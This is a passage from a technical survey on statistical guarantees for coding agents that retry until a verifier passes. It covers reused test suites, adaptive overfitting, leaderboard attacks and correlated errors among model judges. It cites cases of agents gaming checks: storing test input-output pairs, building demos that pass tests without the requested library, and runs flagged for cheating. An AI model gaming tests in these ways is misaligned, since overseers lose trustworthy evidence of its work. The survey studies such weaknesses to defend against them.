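| Wrapper, α = 0.05 | 0 | 110 | 1 | 7.2 |

The one-step rule accepts nothing at the stricter levels because no score can produce a p-value below 0.146. The wrapper can still accept at those levels because it combines evidence from several moderately good scores.

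At α = 0.20, the one-step rule is a stronger competitor. It delivered 143 correct programs and 6 wrong ones. The wrapper at α = 0.10 delivered 114 correct programs and no wrong ones, but it used more than four times as many attempts per release. The wrapper therefore gave up 29 correct programs to avoid 6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if avoiding one wrong program matters more than delivering about five correct ones.

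Zero false releases in 30 infeasible tasks is also weak evidence of a low error rate. A rule that releases on 9.5% of infeasible tasks has a 5% chance of making no errors on 30 of them, so the 95% upper bound on the wrapper's false release rate is about 9.5%. To show a rate below 5% with the same confidence, the study would have needed at least 59 infeasible tasks without a release.

The results also depend on the number of visible tests. With 20 tests instead of 30, the wrapper at α = 0.10 released on 65% of feasible tasks, after nine attempts on average. With 10 tests, it released on none, because even perfect scores could not bring the evidence to 10 within ten attempts.

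### What a release certifies

Because the guarantee covers only infeasible tasks, the wrapper may still release a wrong candidate on a feasible one. In the running example, suppose each attempt gets one check, and the agent is right 30% of the time on feasible tasks and never on infeasible ones. A candidate then passes with probability 0.41 on a feasible task and 0.2 on an infeasible one. A pass therefore multiplies the evidence that the task is feasible (the likelihood ratio) by 2.05, and a fail multiplies it by 0.74. On a feasible task, the evidence takes at least 26 attempts on average to reach 20.

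The evidence rises only after a pass, so the loop always releases a candidate that has just passed. On this task, 34% of passing candidates are wrong. If attempts are independent, earlier results carry no information about the latest candidate, so the released candidate is wrong 34% of the time, the same as under the one-pass rule. After 26 attempts, the user has good evidence that the agent can solve the task, but the earlier attempts haven't strengthened the evidence that the released candidate is correct.

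The MBPP+ experiment hardly tests this weakness, because feasible tasks were easy for the model. Its programs on these tasks were correct 81% to 86% of the time at every attempt from the first to the tenth.

In one of Cho and Sun's examples, the wrapper nearly released a wrong program. Task Mbpp/643 asks for a function that detects the letter z inside a word but not at either end. The first, fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth programs were correct and passed all 30 visible tests. The other five were wrong and passed 29, yet each still raised the evidence by 19%. After eight attempts the total was 8.87, and the ninth program, which was correct, raised it to 13.8. If the ninth had been another wrong program that passed 29 tests, the total would have been 10.5, and the wrapper would have released that program.

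Much of that evidence came from earlier programs. Without the multipliers from the five wrong programs, the total after nine attempts would have been 5.9, too low for a release. A user who needs a guarantee for the output itself can use the pooled total as a screen, then run fresh checks on the current candidate with its own share of the error budget.

### When the agent repeats the same mistake

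Task Mbpp/74 asks whether two sequences follow the same pattern. The model never solved it, but all ten of its programs passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each one multiplied the evidence by 1.185:

| Attempt | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 5.47 |
| 13 | 9.1 (if the pattern continued) |
| 14 | 10.8 (if the pattern continued) |

Cho and Sun present this as a case of safe abstention, but the evidence stayed below 10 only because the run ended after ten attempts. At the same rate, it would cross 10 at the fourteenth attempt and 20 at the eighteenth. At α = 0.20 the threshold is 5, which this run crosses at the tenth attempt. The wrapper's one false release at that level also came at the tenth attempt, so this run accounts for it.

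The wrapper's betting function also affected the result. When Cho and Sun raised its exponent from 0.7 to 0.9, the wrapper made one false release at α = 0.10, on the ninth attempt. With the same cap of 10, the scores on Mbpp/74 would cross the threshold on that attempt, so the false release was probably on that task.

The dominance assumption fails on this task. It implies that a wrong candidate has at most a 36/170 (21%) chance of passing 29 or more tests, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Ten such scores in a row would then have a probability of less than one in five million. But a model that has written one program with a particular bug is likely to write the next with the same bug and get the same score, so such a run is far more likely than that.

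Cho and Sun's check of the pool could not detect this problem. They combined 88 wrong programs from ten infeasible tasks and looked at how often small p-values occurred. Ten of the 88 (11%) had perfect visible scores, which is below the 14.6% that a valid p-value allows. But the check gives the same result whether those ten came from ten different tasks or from ten attempts at one task. If they had all come from one task, that run would have reached an evidence total of 85.

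Repeated perfect scores are the most dangerous case. If an agent keeps resubmitting, with small edits, a wrong program that passes every visible test, the program reaches 10 at the sixth attempt and 20 at the seventh, well before a ten-attempt cap. To satisfy the assumption here, the pool would have to contain only perfect scores. Every new score would then have a p-value of 1, and the wrapper would never release anything.

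Rerunning the same tests on unchanged work poses a related risk. One stopping rule that Yang and colleagues tested submits a patch once it has passed twice unchanged. A pooled rule that treated each rerun as a new attempt would count more evidence without gaining any information. The wrapper could skip exact duplicates, but it would still count an edit that renames a variable and leaves the bug in place.

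### How much error the guarantee can absorb

Cho and Sun also work out what happens if the p-values deviate slightly from the distribution used for calibration. They measure the deviation by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If this distance is at most ε at every attempt, whatever the history, and one attempt can multiply the evidence by at most M, the probability of a false release within T attempts is at most

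α(1 + Mε)<sup>T</sup>.

The proof slightly modifies the usual argument. Each expected multiplier may now be as high as 1 + Mε instead of 1. Dividing the evidence by 1 + Mε after every attempt restores a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the divided evidence.

Cho and Sun illustrate the bound with M = 1, but evidence that never grows can't reach any release threshold. Their own betting function has a maximum of about 4.06. With that value and α = 0.10, the bound is as follows:

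| Deviation per attempt (ε) | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Bound exceeds 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.4% | 12.2% | 15.0% | 569 attempts |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 73% | Over 100% | 58 attempts |
| 0.05 | 63% | Over 100% | Over 100% | 13 attempts |

A one-point deviation is tolerable over ten attempts but leaves no guarantee after 58. The true false-release rate may be lower than the bound, but a user who wants unlimited retries can't rely on that. If an agent repeats the same mistake, the bound becomes uninformative almost immediately. On Mbpp/74, for example, if the next program is certain to pass exactly 29 tests, its distance from a random draw from the pool is 0.93, and the bound exceeds 100% at the second attempt.

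A user who knows ε can apply a correction based on the proof. If the wrapper divides the evidence by 1 + Mε after each attempt, the bound returns to α for any number of retries. With ε = 0.05, a perfect score then multiplies the evidence by 1.30 instead of 1.56, so a release at α = 0.10 takes at least nine attempts instead of six. A program that passes 29 tests lowers the evidence slightly. If ε could be as high as 0.14, even a perfect score would no longer raise the evidence, so the wrapper could never release.

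### Limits on power

No release rule can act differently on two tasks that look the same to it. Cho and Sun express this limit with the same distance. Let d be the total variation distance between the records that feasible and infeasible tasks produce, including all candidates and scores. Then

P(release, if feasible) ≤ P(release, if infeasible) + d.

This follows because whether the rule releases depends only on the record, and d is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event determined by the record. A rule that releases on at most 5% of infeasible tasks and at least 80% of feasible ones therefore needs d to be at least 0.75.

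A large d is necessary but not sufficient for a rule to release on most feasible tasks. Suppose 30% of infeasible tasks produce records that are indistinguishable from those of feasible tasks, and the other 70% are obvious failures. Then d is 0.7, and with α = 0.05 the formula allows releases on up to 75% of feasible tasks. But a rule that releases on a share r of feasible tasks also releases on the same share of the indistinguishable infeasible ones, and so on at least 0.3r of all infeasible tasks. Keeping 0.3r at or below 0.05 limits r to about 17%. More attempts help only if they reveal differences between the two groups, which they may never do if a wrong program passes every visible test.

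Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound on the chance of release for feasible tasks. The bound applies only when correct candidates supply more evidence than the threshold requires, and it is loose over short runs. In their main setting, if every program were correct and passed all visible tests, the wrapper would always release at the sixth attempt, but the theorem would guarantee only a 16% chance of release within ten.

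### Learning from complete runs

Other methods calibrate on records of whole runs instead of a pool of single scores. An early one, *E-valuator* (2025), uses labelled runs to estimate how much more likely a sequence of verifier scores is in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one. It updates this ratio after each of the agent's actions and flags the run as a failure when the ratio is high enough. Its guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs. A retry loop could use it to decide when to give up, but the guarantee does not limit false accepts.

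In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that another attempt can ruin a correct answer. Their rule, VRR-Stop, uses estimates of four rates: how often the verifier passes wrong work, how often it rejects correct work, how often a repair fixes a wrong answer (r), and how often a repair breaks a correct one (b). After several checks of the current answer, the rule estimates the probability that the answer is correct and triggers another repair only if this probability is below r/(r + b), the point at which the expected gain and loss from a repair are equal.

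In a deliberately difficult test on grade-school maths problems, VRR-Stop got the correct answer 60.6 percentage points more often than a loop that always made five repairs. But it does not limit false accepts. If repairs fix 5% of wrong answers and break 45% of correct ones, the rule's cut-off is a 10% chance of being correct. It would therefore submit an answer that is 80% likely to be wrong, because another repair is more likely to break the answer than fix it. It also submits the current answer when its attempts run out, instead of abstaining.

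Hegazy and colleagues come closest to solving the problem of repeated mistakes. Their method tests the null hypothesis that a candidate is wrong, and it allows any dependence between candidates within a run. It requires independence only between runs, so the user must supply complete past runs from the same agent and mix of tasks, with a correctness label for every candidate.

At each round, the method compares the latest scores with those of the wrong candidates at the same round in past runs. Suppose there are N of these. A fitted model gives each of the N + 1 cases a number that measures how much it looks like a correct candidate, and the current candidate's e-value is

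(N + 1) × its own number / the sum of all N + 1 numbers.

The e-value averages exactly 1 over all N + 1 cases. If the current candidate is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of these cases, so its expected e-value is 1. The method divides the error budget over the rounds, as in alpha-spending, rather than multiplying e-values from different rounds. This works under any dependence between the rounds. An agent that repeats its mistakes does not weaken the guarantee, because past runs include the same tendency.

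This division makes the thresholds very high. In one simulation with 50 rounds, equal shares and α = 0.10, a candidate needed an e-value of 500 to be accepted on its own evidence, but with 100 past runs, the e-value can't exceed 101. Hegazy and colleagues therefore increase all the shares by a common factor, which they choose with a second set of labelled runs.

This factor is hard to choose because increasing it does not always increase errors. A larger factor makes the loop accept earlier, and an earlier candidate may be correct when a later one is wrong. The method therefore picks the largest factor that would pass the calibration test regardless of which errors the new run contains. In the simulation, where the verifier became more misleading during each run, the first accepted candidate was wrong 8.2% of the time, against a target error rate of 10%.

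The guarantee is an average over tasks, so the error rate on the hardest ones can still be high. In the MBPP+ experiment, where 17% of tasks were infeasible, a loop could release an output on 30% of the infeasible tasks and still keep its overall rate of false accepts near 5%, provided it made no errors on the others. The method also fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance and needs new labelled runs whenever a change to the agent or the tasks affects how runs unfold.

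## When the same tests are used again

The guarantees for repeated checks and for alpha-spending both assume that a wrong candidate's chance of passing stays below the ceiling f, whatever happened earlier in the run. Newly drawn tests satisfy this assumption, but reusing the same tests on later candidates can break it. Most coding agents run the same test suite after every edit, and Cho and Sun's MBPP+ experiment scored all ten programs for a task on the same 30 visible tests.

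### A suite is random only once

Suppose a developer tests a function on 100 randomly drawn inputs, and the agent's program gives wrong results on 1% of all possible inputs. Before the inputs are drawn, the program has a 37% chance of passing the suite, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. Once they are drawn, the suite either contains an input that exposes the bug or it doesn't, so rerunning the same program on it will always give the same result.

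A second run of the same tests on the same program adds no evidence. Reuse also affects new candidates, because each verdict gives the agent information about the suite. When a program fails, the agent learns that the suite contains at least one input on which that program is wrong. It can then fix the program only on inputs that the suite probably contains, so the next candidate may be more likely to pass without being much more correct. Lu points out that if the verifier is a model, sampling a new judgement does not solve this problem when the benchmark stays the same.

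### One hidden task

Lu gives a small example of how this happens. The verifier picks one task at random from N and keeps it hidden. Candidate 1 can solve only task 1, candidate 2 only task 2, and so on. The verifier runs each candidate on the hidden task and reports whether it passes.

Before the run, each candidate has a 1/N chance of passing, but every failure rules out one task. After j − 1 failures, N − j + 1 tasks remain, all equally likely, so candidate j passes with probability 1/(N − j + 1). If the agent tries all N candidates, one is certain to pass, although that candidate solves only one of the N tasks.

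If the verifier instead picks a new task for every attempt, the chance stays at 1/N throughout. The probability of at least one pass in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − 1/N)<sup>N</sup>. With N = 20, the two cases compare as follows:

| Attempt | Chance of a pass after earlier failures, same task | Same, new task each time | Pass by this attempt, same task | Same, new task each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
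| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 19 | 50% | 5% | 95% | 62% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 64% |

Hiding the task from the agent is not enough to preserve the 5% ceiling when the same tests are used again. Any rule that requires the ceiling to hold after every history of attempts therefore fails, including one that multiplies scores across attempts.

A user can still add up the chances calculated before the run, as long as the verdicts do not influence which candidates come next. The order of the candidates here does not depend on the hidden task, so candidate j still has an overall probability of 1/N of passing. The probability of a pass within t attempts is the sum of these probabilities, t/N.

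More detailed verdicts influence the agent's later attempts. Suppose the hidden task is one of 1,000 numbered tasks, and each failure also reveals whether its number is higher or lower than the one tried. An agent that always tries the middle of the remaining range finds the task within ten attempts. With only pass or fail verdicts, ten attempts succeed 1% of the time.

### When the agent sees only pass or fail

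The same reasoning gives a guarantee for an ordinary test suite. Suppose the suite contains n tests drawn independently at random, and a program counts as wrong if it fails on at least a fraction e of inputs from the same source. A particular wrong program passes the suite with probability at most (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose also that the loop stops at the first pass and, after a failure, tells the agent only that the attempt failed.

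1. The agent writes its first candidate before it has any information about the suite.
2. It writes a second candidate only if the first one fails. Since "fail" is all it learns, the second candidate is the same for every suite that rejects the first.
3. This holds for every later attempt. The only history that leads to candidate t is t − 1 failures in a row, so the agent is working through a list that does not depend on the suite.
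4. The probability that any wrong program among the first t on the list passes is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, or t(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

An agent usually makes random choices as it writes. The argument holds for each possible set of choices, and therefore for the average over all of them.

With e = 0.01 and an error budget of 0.05, one candidate needs 299 tests and 1,000 candidates need 986. Every tenfold increase in candidates adds about 229 tests. At e = 0.001, the required numbers are roughly ten times larger, about 3,000 and 9,900. A stricter definition of "wrong" therefore adds many more tests than extra retries do.

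The agent's skill at reading verdicts makes no difference here, because however long the agent reasons about a failure, it could have planned the same response before the run.

The bound depends on stopping at the first pass. Yang and colleagues found that some coding agents keep changing a patch after it has passed. If the loop can continue after up to two passes, the agent's next step depends on when those passes came. Over 1,000 attempts there are about 167 million possible histories, and 2,182 tests are enough to cover them. That is slightly more than twice as many tests as before, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories.

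### What detailed feedback costs

Real agents receive much more than a pass or a fail. Suppose each failure comes with one of 256 possible messages, or 8 bits. Depending on the messages, the agent's second candidate could be any of 256 programs, and its third any of 65,536. The possible candidates form a tree instead of a list, and the bound has to cover every program in the tree.

By the hundredth attempt, the tree contains about 256<sup>99</sup> programs. The table gives the number of tests the argument requires, again with e = 0.01 and a budget of 0.05.

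| Feedback with each failure | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 528 | 757 | 986 |
| 1 bit | 988 | 7,195 | about 69,000 |
| 8 bits | 5,265 | about 55,000 | about 550,000 |

Without feedback, the suite grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. With 8 bits per failure, every attempt adds about 550 tests.

These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but an agent tested on a smaller suite will not necessarily overfit. The argument assumes that every program in the tree is wrong and that every message is possible. In practice, an agent uses much of its feedback to fix real bugs, and many different messages may lead it to the same next edit.

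Still, nobody can improve the bound much without assuming something about the agent. In the example with 1,000 tasks, ten attempts with higher-or-lower feedback cover a tree of 1,023 candidates, just enough to reach every task. A similar failure can happen with ordinary tests. If each failure message shows an input and its correct output, the agent can submit a program that stores the pairs. This lookup table passes all 299 tests by the 300th attempt at the latest, but it may be wrong on every other input.

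A user can also count programs instead of histories. If every candidate is an edit of at most 40 bytes to a fixed file, there are slightly more than 256<sup>40</sup> candidates. About 22,400 tests are enough to cover all of them, so the guarantee holds whatever feedback the agent receives and however many times it retries. This is practical only for small edits, because the same calculation gives 5.5 million tests for new programs of up to 10,000 bytes.

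### Reusable holdouts and leaderboards

This kind of counting comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies how statistical guarantees change when an analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers from the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule. If a procedure goes wrong with probability at most β for any input chosen in advance, and earlier answers could have led to any of M inputs, then it goes wrong on the input actually chosen with probability at most Mβ. If the earlier answers total k bits, M is at most 2<sup>k</sup>.

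One experiment shows how much reusing test data can inflate a model's score. An analyst had 10,000 training records and another 10,000 in a holdout, a set reserved for testing. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no model could predict the labels for new records with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a model. The model scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

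To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues built a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and still let the analyst find a good model when 20 of the attributes carried information.

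The formal guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. With 100 questions, a budget of ten and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 14 million holdout records to keep answers accurate to within ten percentage points. The researchers say the theorem's constants are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser settings for their experiment.

A second method, SparseValidate, is closer to a retry loop. It answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and stops after B answers of "yes". With m questions, there are at most m<sup>B</sup> answer histories to cover, however the analyst chooses the questions. A loop that stops at its first pass is the simplest case (B = 1), since every earlier answer was "no".

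Competition organisers face the same problem when entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. An entrant submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote has an expected error of about 39% on those labels but still 50% on new data.

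The Ladder mechanism reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows about 100 improvements, and an entrant's score history is determined by when those improvements happened and what the new scores were. The mechanism's error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can make the error grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

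Blum and Hardt also reran a real contest on the competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard. They argue that reuse does little harm if entrants only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best, because this imitates the Ladder. Similarly, a coding agent that ignores everything except the final pass or fail result is much less likely to overfit than one that studies every message.

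Sharing a test set weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Several agents that share a test set and exchange results resemble one entrant with several accounts. If they see only pass or fail and all stop at the first pass, their attempts add up, so ten agents with 100 attempts each need the 986 tests calculated for 1,000 candidates.

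No method can answer unlimited adaptive questions accurately from a fixed sample. Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) proved, under a standard hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can give valid answers to more than roughly n³ adaptive questions about averages from n records. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the number can be exponential in n. Steinke and Ullman's *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to roughly n², which nearly matches what efficient algorithms can achieve. These limits apply when every question must get an accurate numerical answer. The Ladder avoids them by reporting only improvements, and a retry loop needs even less, since it only has to avoid passing a wrong program.

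Recent work applies the same accounting to agents that improve themselves. In *VERSE* (2026), an optimiser rewrites an agent's harness and receives validation results after each round. The bound on overfitting depends on how many values that feedback can take, not on the length or complexity of what the optimiser writes. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) covers the case where every update is tested on the same set of validation tasks. Only accepted updates change the agent, so the number of tasks needed depends on the maximum number of accepted updates.

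### How often passing programs fail hidden tests

Several 2026 studies ran agents' work on tests that the agents had not seen. In one, *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, models wrote code with access to some functional and security tests. Depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden ones. One such program, which validated web addresses, mishandled hidden cases such as deeply nested subdomains.

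Part of this study separates weak tests from overfitting. In one setting, all 55 first drafts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the visible tests, so the model made no revisions and had no failure feedback to overfit to. Five of the drafts (9%) still failed hidden tests, entirely because of gaps in the visible tests. Allowing more retries would not have helped, because there were no visible failures to fix.

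*SWE-Gate* (2026) found a larger gap with a second suite that checked constraints of the kind human reviewers impose. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of them (34.3%) failed the constraint tests, even though the models had been told the constraints. Those 221 patches may still have done what the functional tests were meant to check, so the result shows how much a suite can leave out but is little evidence about the effect of reusing tests.

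When agents write their own tests, a pass can be almost no evidence that the code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended software in successive stages. Only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. Among comparable attempts at the same stage, 52.9% of those with a passing self-test succeeded, compared with 47.9% of those with a failing one. The odds of success were thus 1.2 times as high after a pass as after a fail, whereas in the running example they would be 36 times as high.

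Some of those failures concern interfaces instead of behaviour. Of 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests, 236 did so because the test suite would not compile, often because the agent had chosen a different function name or parameter type. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on one codebase. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 did four to five percentage points better on the next request when they could see the tests from earlier ones. Those tests helped them avoid breaking old features and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. This leakage improved the agents' work as measured by the hidden tests, so information about a suite does not always lead to overfitting.

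Human programmers also write wrong programs that pass fixed test suites. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used coding agents to write new tests for 106 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs among the 20,375 that the official suites had accepted, or 2.9%. Tests from five agents together exposed at least 906, or 4.4%. The official suites were still stronger overall, rejecting 1,136 wrong programs that the first agent's tests missed.

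None of these studies measures how much of the gap comes from reuse. To do that, researchers would need to compare wrong programs from early and late attempts on the same suite, then repeat the comparison with a new suite for each attempt. They would also have to account for task difficulty, since later attempts come mostly from harder tasks. In *FeatureArc*, for example, the low success rate after a failed stage could come from harder tasks, bugs left by that stage, or both.

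The quality of a reused test affects how many tasks an agent solves. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a test for each bug and another revised its patch up to five times against that test, which neither agent could change during the revisions. The repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks without a test. Tests written by an untrained copy of the same model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol raised it to 65.3%. Freezing the test stopped the repair agent from weakening it, but a bad test then misled every revision.

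Agents can also pass a test suite without delivering what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests built a throwaway demo that passed them and left the requested library unused or missing. More tests of the same kind would not catch this, because they would not check that the library exists and is used.

### Using new tests as evidence first

Alpha-spending is valid again if every candidate gets new tests. With a cap of 100 candidates and the error budget split equally among them, each candidate must pass 757 new tests. The loop can run these one at a time and stop at the first failure, so a program that fails on 1% of inputs is rejected after about 100 tests on average. Checking 99 such programs and one correct one takes about 10,700 tests, roughly a fifth of the 55,000 that the counting argument requires for a reused suite with 8 bits of feedback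 per candidate.

With new tests, the loop can also show the agent every failure in full. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), the agent uses each new batch of experimental data first as evidence, under an analysis chosen in advance, and only then as feedback for new candidates. A coding loop can do the same by adding used tests to the agent's visible suite. They can still catch old bugs, but passing them no longer counts as evidence.

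Newly generated tests may repeat earlier ones if they come from a small pool. Chettupalli and Dingari generate hidden task variants for each exam in their skill registry, but an agent skill could still contain a lookup table with answers to most of the possible variants. The registry therefore estimates what share of the variants the table covers and rejects the skill if the share is too high.

When new tests are hard to produce, a developer can keep the old tests and add more. If the agent sees only pass or fail, the old tests still count, because the candidates it produces do not depend on which tests are in the suite. Under the 6α/(π²t²) schedule with e = 0.01, the suite needs 348 tests for the first candidate, 806 by the tenth and 1,265 by the hundredth. Every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 458 tests, and the total false-accept probability stays within 0.05 however long the run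 lasts. Tests must be drawn at random to count towards these totals, but the developer may also add others aimed at a particular bug.

Withholding the details of failures makes the agent less efficient. In an experiment on small logic programs, Lu compared a search that received only a pass or fail result with one that also received an input on which the program was wrong. With 2,187 possible programs, the first needed 1,094 verifier calls on average and the second about 10. Lu's verifier checked every possible input, so the extra feedback could not lead to a false accept. With a suite that samples inputs, the same feedback would speed up the search but weaken the guarantee.

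A separate final suite avoids most of this trade-off. The agent works on a visible suite with full feedback and submits a candidate to the hidden final suite only when it is ready to stop. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) uses a similar split, hiding 30% to 60% of the tests and using them only for reporting. The hidden tests include rephrased requests and boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the limit for a refund. Similarly, Kaggle uses private leaderboards to determine the final ranking after a contest closes.

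If the loop uses the final suite once and abstains after a failure, 299 random tests keep the false-accept probability within 0.05, even if the agent made a million edits first. If the loop resumes after a failure, each submission to the final suite counts as one attempt, but edits tested only on the visible suite do not. Allowing ten submissions then requires a suite of 528 tests, provided the agent learns only that each one failed. In production, TDAD instead moves failed hidden tests into the visible suite and rebuilds the agent. This helps the agent fix the problem, but the rebuilt version needs a new final suite for a pass to carry the same guarantee.

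## When checks share errors or the agent learns to pass

Drawing new tests for every candidate stops the agent from learning what a suite contains. The false-pass rate can still exceed its ceiling if the verifier makes the same mistake every time it checks a particular candidate, or if the agent gets better at producing wrong work that passes.

### Wrong candidates that always pass

Suppose the verifier is a model judge that passes 20% of wrong candidates, as in the running example. Suppose also that 5% of wrong candidates have a flaw the judge always misses, so they pass every check, while the other 95% pass each check with probability 0.158. The average pass rate is still 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 ≈ 0.2, so a user who checked many wrong candidates once each would measure f as about 0.2.

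The difference appears when the loop repeats the check, because a wrong candidate then passes all k checks with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158<sup>k</sup> instead of 0.2<sup>k</sup>. The last two columns show the share of accepted outputs that are wrong when 30% of attempts are correct and s = 0.9.

| Passes required | Wrong candidate gets through, same f for all | Wrong candidate gets through, 5% always pass | Wrong share of accepts, same f for all | Wrong share of accepts, 5% always pass |
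|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.0% | 0.03% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | under 0.001% | 25.1% |

Each wrong candidate has at least a 5% chance of passing, however many checks the loop runs, and 5% is the whole error budget. No spending schedule can keep the risk of a false accept within that budget. Even if the entire budget went to the first candidate, a second wrong candidate would raise the risk to at least 9.75%, and after 14 wrong candidates a false accept is more likely than not.

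The ceiling fails because each pass makes the next one more likely. A wrong candidate passes its first check 20% of the time, but its chance of passing again is 37% after one pass and 99% after four. Wald's test, which assumes a 20% chance on every check, accepts 7.5% of wrong candidates instead of 4.3%.

Zhao and colleagues give the general form in their Corollary 23. Each correct candidate has its own probability U of passing a check, and each wrong one has its own probability V. If p is the probability that an attempt is correct, the odds that an accepted candidate is wrong are

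((1 − p)/p) × E[V<sup>k</sup>] / E[U<sup>k</sup>],

where E stands for the average over candidates. The average of V<sup>k</sup> is never smaller than the k-th power of the average V, so a calculation with a single f can only understate how many wrong candidates get through.

Adding checks can increase the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the table, this share is lowest at three checks and then rises, because each further check rejects a tenth of the remaining correct candidates but almost none of the remaining wrong ones.

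A deterministic check can also have a blind spot. Bhardwaj and colleagues found one in a check for invented legal citations. The check built its search pattern from the same reference list it validated against, so it never examined a fabricated case from a law reporter missing from the list. V is 1 for such a citation, and rerunning the check on new documents would not reveal the problem.

Corollary 24 in Zhao and colleagues' paper allows checks on the same candidate to depend on each other in any way. The odds then depend only on how often the complete procedure accepts correct and wrong candidates. Both corollaries still assume that attempts are independent draws, so they do not cover an agent that repeats the same flaw across drafts.

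### How often verifiers repeat or share a mistake

The simplest way to get a second check is to ask the same judge again. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 257 coding-agent runs twice. The two reviews agreed with a kappa of at least 0.99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

High accuracy explains part of that agreement, since the first pass caught all 55 runs in which an agent had cheated. But it also flagged four or five of the 202 honest runs, depending on how much of the record it read. If those flags had been random slips, the second pass would mostly have flagged other runs, and kappa would have been about 0.89. Instead, the judge repeated its flags because it was reacting to actual events in the transcripts, such as an attempt to use the network. The study doesn't directly estimate how often a judge repeats a false pass, because these flags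 were on honest runs. Because repeated calls can share errors, Lu excludes correlated judge calls from the theorem on repeated checks, and adds that repeated agreement does not show that a judge is right.

Different models are less alike than two calls to one model, but they still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

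k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges this is 2.2, and with the same φ no panel of any size can exceed 1/φ, or 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 319 items all nine gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, though some of these items are ambiguous even to people. The panel also had about two effective votes on a different kind of task, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

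Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Upgrading every judge on a panel may therefore make each one more accurate but the panel less diverse.

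The judge in the table above also has a correlation of 0.21 between its checks of wrong candidates, but that number alone does not determine how much repeated checks can help. If V instead varied smoothly across wrong candidates, following a beta distribution with the same mean and correlation, requiring ten passes would let through 0.2% of wrong candidates instead of 5%. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors shared by most judges affect a consensus differently from errors concentrated in a small group. A user cannot tell which case applies from the average correlation alone.

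Judges built in different ways can still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster specialised judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and combining the two kinds brought only small gains.

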